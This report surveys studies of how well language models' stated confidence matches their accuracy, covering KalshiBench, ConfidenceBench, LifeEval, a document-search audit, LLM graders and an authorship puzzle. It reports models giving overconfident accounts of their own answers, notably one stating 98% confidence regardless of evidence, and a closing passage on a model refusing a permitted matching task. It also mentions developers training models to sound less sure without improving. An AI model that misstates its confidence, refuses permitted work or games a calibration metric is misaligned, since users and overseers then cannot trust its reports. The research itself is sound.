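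Any new figures would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, because changes to the questions or answer key affect calibration error. Replacing easy questions with harder ones lowers accuracy, which raises the calibration error of a model that keeps stating the same confidence. Correcting errors in the answer key has the opposite effect.

The original questions have been public since early 2025, so models may have seen them in training, and better answer keys would not fix that. A model that recognises a question can answer it correctly and with justified confidence, which lowers its calibration error without making it any better at judging its answers to unfamiliar questions. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this, but Scale reports no results on it.

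## Confidence on private questions and on events after training

Any public test, including Humanity's Last Exam, can understate a model's overconfidence if the model was trained on some of the questions. Suppose a model was trained on 40 of a test's 100 questions and answers all 40 correctly with 100% confidence. On the other 60, its stated confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 30 points. Over the whole test, its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 70%, so the gap is only 18 points. If its successor was trained on 70 of the questions and is otherwise the same, the gap over the whole test shrinks to 9 points without any improvement on new questions.

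Testers can avoid this by keeping their questions private, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Testers can also ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. But questions about events in autumn 2025 are a fair test of GPT-5.2 and not of a model trained on data from 2026, so testers can't keep using the same set of events to compare one generation with the next.

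### Forecasting events after training

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade on the outcome of future events, such as elections and sports matches. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from 300 Kalshi questions. All of them closed within 46 days after 1 October 2025, which Nel gives as the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and give a number from 0 to 100.

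The first three columns below are Nel's results. The calibration error is the plain average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be compared with the root-mean-square figures from Humanity's Last Exam. In the last two columns, the models' numbers are treated differently, for reasons explained below the table.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Average confidence in own answer | Brier score, recalculated |
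|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 74% | about 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 74% | about 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 67% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 79% | about 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 65% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 80% | about 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 82% | about 0.26 |

About 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have a Brier score of 0.24. Only Opus 4.5's published score is better than that. Nel concludes that the other four did worse than uninformed guessing and that longer reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse.

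Most of GPT-5.2's poor result is probably due to its misunderstanding the prompt. The number was supposed to be the probability of "yes", so a model that is 95% sure of "no" should write 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a confident forecast of "yes". The prompt made this mistake easy to make, because it ended with the instruction that if the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time.

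GPT-5.2 misread the prompt most often. It gave a number of 50 or more with at least 230 of its "no" answers, compared with at least 161 for DeepSeek, 141 for Kimi, 108 for Qwen and 14 for Claude. Claude's calibration error is therefore low partly because it followed the instructions more often.

Nel also reports how confident each model was in its own answer, both overall and when it was wrong. The last column is a rough recalculation from these figures and the distribution of the numbers. By this recalculation, Claude and DeepSeek beat the constant forecast's 0.24, Kimi roughly matches it, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen are slightly worse. With 300 questions, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

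All five models were still overconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 15 points above its accuracy, compared with 4 or 5 points for Claude. That 15-point gap is considerable, but much smaller than the 40-point average gap that the published calibration error implies. When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, it was wrong 28% of the time.

KalshiBench can't show whether any developer's models improved, because it includes only one model from each. It also shows little difference in forecasting skill between the models. Someone who answered "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time, and the sampling error on each model's accuracy is about five points either way.

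### Private questions across generations

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compare successive models on the same private questions. Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the first author wrote without help from a language model. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
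- calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of an exact word from a well-known book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving the probability that their answer was right. Here the prompt made clear what the number meant.

The Brier score depends on accuracy. One way to allow for this is to compare each model with an imaginary one that has the same accuracy, *a*, and states *a* as its confidence on every question. The last column gives the imaginary model's Brier score, *a* × (1 − *a*). If the real model scores lower, its confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

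| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
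| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 75% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 76% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Anthropic's models improved most clearly. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly fewer questions right than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score was much better. Opus 4.6 was less than two points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its Brier score was almost a third lower. Higher accuracy can't explain either change, so the newer models must have been better at judging their own answers. Opus 4.6 also did better than Opus 4.5 on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam.

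Google's improvement came partly from higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than a constant 69%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better than a constant figure, but more than half of the fall in Brier score between the two models could have come from the 13-point rise in accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, higher accuracy could account for all of Google's improvement.

A newer model is not always better calibrated, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.227. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was mostly either about 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial questions and word recall. Flash-Lite is a smaller tier than Flash, so size may explain some of the difference.

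The test included no older OpenAI model, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was an improvement. But GPT-5 did much better than Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out at about the same time. It also had a lower calibration error than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam. This is some outside support for the view that GPT-5's confidence was well calibrated by the standards of 2025, even though it often guessed when it could have declined to answer.

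The best scores are less impressive than they look, because a quarter of the questions are plainly guesswork. A model that stated 25% confidence on all of those questions and 90% on the rest, and was right exactly that often, would have a Brier score of 0.114. It would come close to the best score in the table just by recognising the type of question, without judging any individual answer.

The unknowable questions may not be entirely unknowable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that models stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right far more often. Some options were probably more likely than others, since kiosks, for example, tend to be certain colours. The human tester got 28% of these questions right.

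That tester was a single volunteer who had one minute per question and could search the internet, so the volunteer's score of 0.105 is only a rough standard for the models. Still, the volunteer beat the score that giving every answer the same confidence would have earned, and did so by a wider margin than any model, perhaps because a successful search makes it obvious which answers can be trusted.

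### Whether more reasoning helps

KalshiBench is poor evidence for Nel's suggestion that long reasoning may lead a model to collect arguments for its first guess, raising its confidence but not its accuracy. The suggestion may still be correct, but much of GPT-5.2's apparent penalty comes from the misread prompt. Nel also ran GPT-5.2 only at its highest effort and compared it with other companies' models, some of which also reason at length. Even after the recalculation, the results cannot show how much of GPT-5.2's 15-point overconfidence comes from reasoning.

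ConfidenceBench has the better comparison because it ran the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then rose to 0.121 at high effort, a change within the normal variation between runs. Accuracy hardly changed, so some extra reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5 judge its answers, but more than the standard amount made no clear difference.

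The type of question probably matters as well. With more time, a model can recheck a calculation or rework the mug-and-marble question and detect an error in its first answer, but it can't work out who will win next month's match. In forecasting, long reasoning could therefore add confidence and little else. Running GPT-5.2 at several effort levels on new forecasting questions, with a clearer prompt, would test this.

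### Confidence that doesn't follow difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions the models were 88% confident on average and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test but mostly underconfident on school-level science questions.

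Five of the six sets were public, so their answers were probably in some models' training data. The sixth, LifeEval, is a new test. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so every question has a correct confidence level. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

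| Model | Average confidence on LifeEval | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% |
| o3 | 54% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% |

On LifeEval, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models were less overconfident than the companies' quick models. Two successive Claude models were underconfident, the first slightly and the second more so. o3's good result is consistent with a low calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam that was probably also o3's. But overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average, and o3 also tended towards overconfidence as the questions became harder. R1's average confidence was close to right on LifeEval, but it was badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, so a good result on LifeEval doesn't necessarily carry over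 to factual questions.

This pattern matters for comparing generations because a new model that is no longer overconfident on a fixed test may still be very overconfident on harder work.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models tools to search and read a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The models answered 41 questions three times each, first with only the relevant documents in the folder and then with many irrelevant ones added. Most also took an easier quiz on reading charts. The table gives average confidence and accuracy for three models, excluding answers without a stated confidence.

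| Model | Chart quiz: confidence / right | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% / 97% | 98% / 83% | 98% / 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% / 97% | 92% / 89% | 88% / 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 84% | 100% / 85% | 94% / 73% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost perfectly calibrated on the chart quiz. Its stated confidence stayed at 98% as the tasks became harder, and by the last column the model was overconfident by 19 points.

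Sol usually stayed confident even when it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found so far. With the full folder, this happened on about 25 of 123 attempts. Sol got 44% of those right, compared with 88% of the rest. It stated less than 90% confidence on only five answers in the whole run, so at least about 20 of the forced answers came with a confidence of 90% or more.

The accuracy figures are less certain than the confidence figures. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Two questions were also faulty. Correcting only for differences in wording changed 46 results across all the models and both versions of the folder, an average of about three points per run. The corrections would narrow Sol's gap, though they probably wouldn't close it. They could also change the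 order of the models, and Sánchez does not rank them.

None of this affects the finding that Sol's confidence barely varied. With only the relevant documents in the folder, all 123 of its answers had confidence of at least 90%, so a user could not have picked out the wrong ones by their confidence, however the answers were graded. Fable 5's confidence varied more, and with the full folder, only one of its six answers with confidence below 60% was right.

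Sánchez tested only one model per company, so the audit can't show a trend. The instructions also required an answer, and no model declined to give one.

### Judging other models' work

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, and a grader's confidence can help decide which cases need a human. Using 2,700 examples from the public collection AggreFact, Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether a piece of text was supported by its source and how sure they were. Every model was right 81% to 83% of the time, after correction for the balance between "true" and "false" cases, so differences in accuracy can't have had much effect on the comparison.

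| Model | Calibration error, plain prompt | With a warning and a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

With the plain prompt, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were slightly worse calibrated than the older ones, and only Google's improved. The Sonnet models showed the opposite trend on ConfidenceBench. Sonnet 4.6 may have become better at judging its own answers but not other people's, or the reference labels may explain the difference. Whether a source supports a sentence is often debatable, and faulty labels would make a newer model look overconfident when it is rightly more confident in its verdict.

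For the last column, the prompt also included a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past and a request to argue both sides before deciding. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. By itself, it lowered the calibration error by about 4 points on average, a drop at least as large as most of the differences between consecutive generations. Since a warning against overconfidence lowered the error, most of the error was probably overconfidence.

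The large effect of this one instruction is a reason to be cautious about all tests of stated confidence. The confidence a model states depends partly on how the tester asks for it, so figures for two generations are comparable only if the prompt was the same. A developer could also lower a new model's stated confidence by training it to sound less sure, without making it better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

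### GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol on an authorship puzzle

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) compares two OpenAI models about two years apart on texts they are unlikely to have seen. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. Each model had to match the answers to the students and say how confident it was. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

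The results below are for the version without information about where the texts came from. Lee defines the gap as average confidence minus accuracy, so it measures overall overconfidence and doesn't compare confidence on right answers with confidence on wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | +60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 |
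| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate than GPT-4o and less confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy almost disappeared. If only accuracy had changed, confidence would have stayed at 86%.

Sol's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it couldn't be used to tell which answers to trust. GPT-4o's confidence was lower on right answers than on wrong ones.

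The small gap may also be partly luck, because there were only three texts. Sol's accuracy fell to 54% when Lee described the texts as coming from a college biology exam, and rose to 84% when she noted that writers adapt their style to their readers. Its confidence averaged 62% over all the versions that asked for a match. If it stayed near that level throughout, Sol was somewhat overconfident in the first case and clearly underconfident in the second. Sol also stated 98% confidence on Sánchez's documents almost regardless of the evidence, which is another reason not to treat the authorship result as a general improvement.

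DeepSeek V4 did worst of the six models. It matched fewer texts correctly than random guessing would on average, yet had the highest confidence. It also criticised itself most readily after Lee revealed the true ages, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from these explanations. Its results do suggest that a model's fluent explanation of a mistake is a poor sign of how good its judgement is.

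GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never abstained, while in 15 sessions GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the texts. This seems at odds with AA-Omniscience, where Sol hardly ever declined to answer. Twelve of the 15 refusals came when Lee mentioned the college exam, and in some replies Sol said that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. Sol may have recognised that it didn't know, but it may equally have been reluctant to guess personal details about students. Asking it to match the same texts to something less personal, such as the writers' favourite sports, would help distinguish the two explanations.
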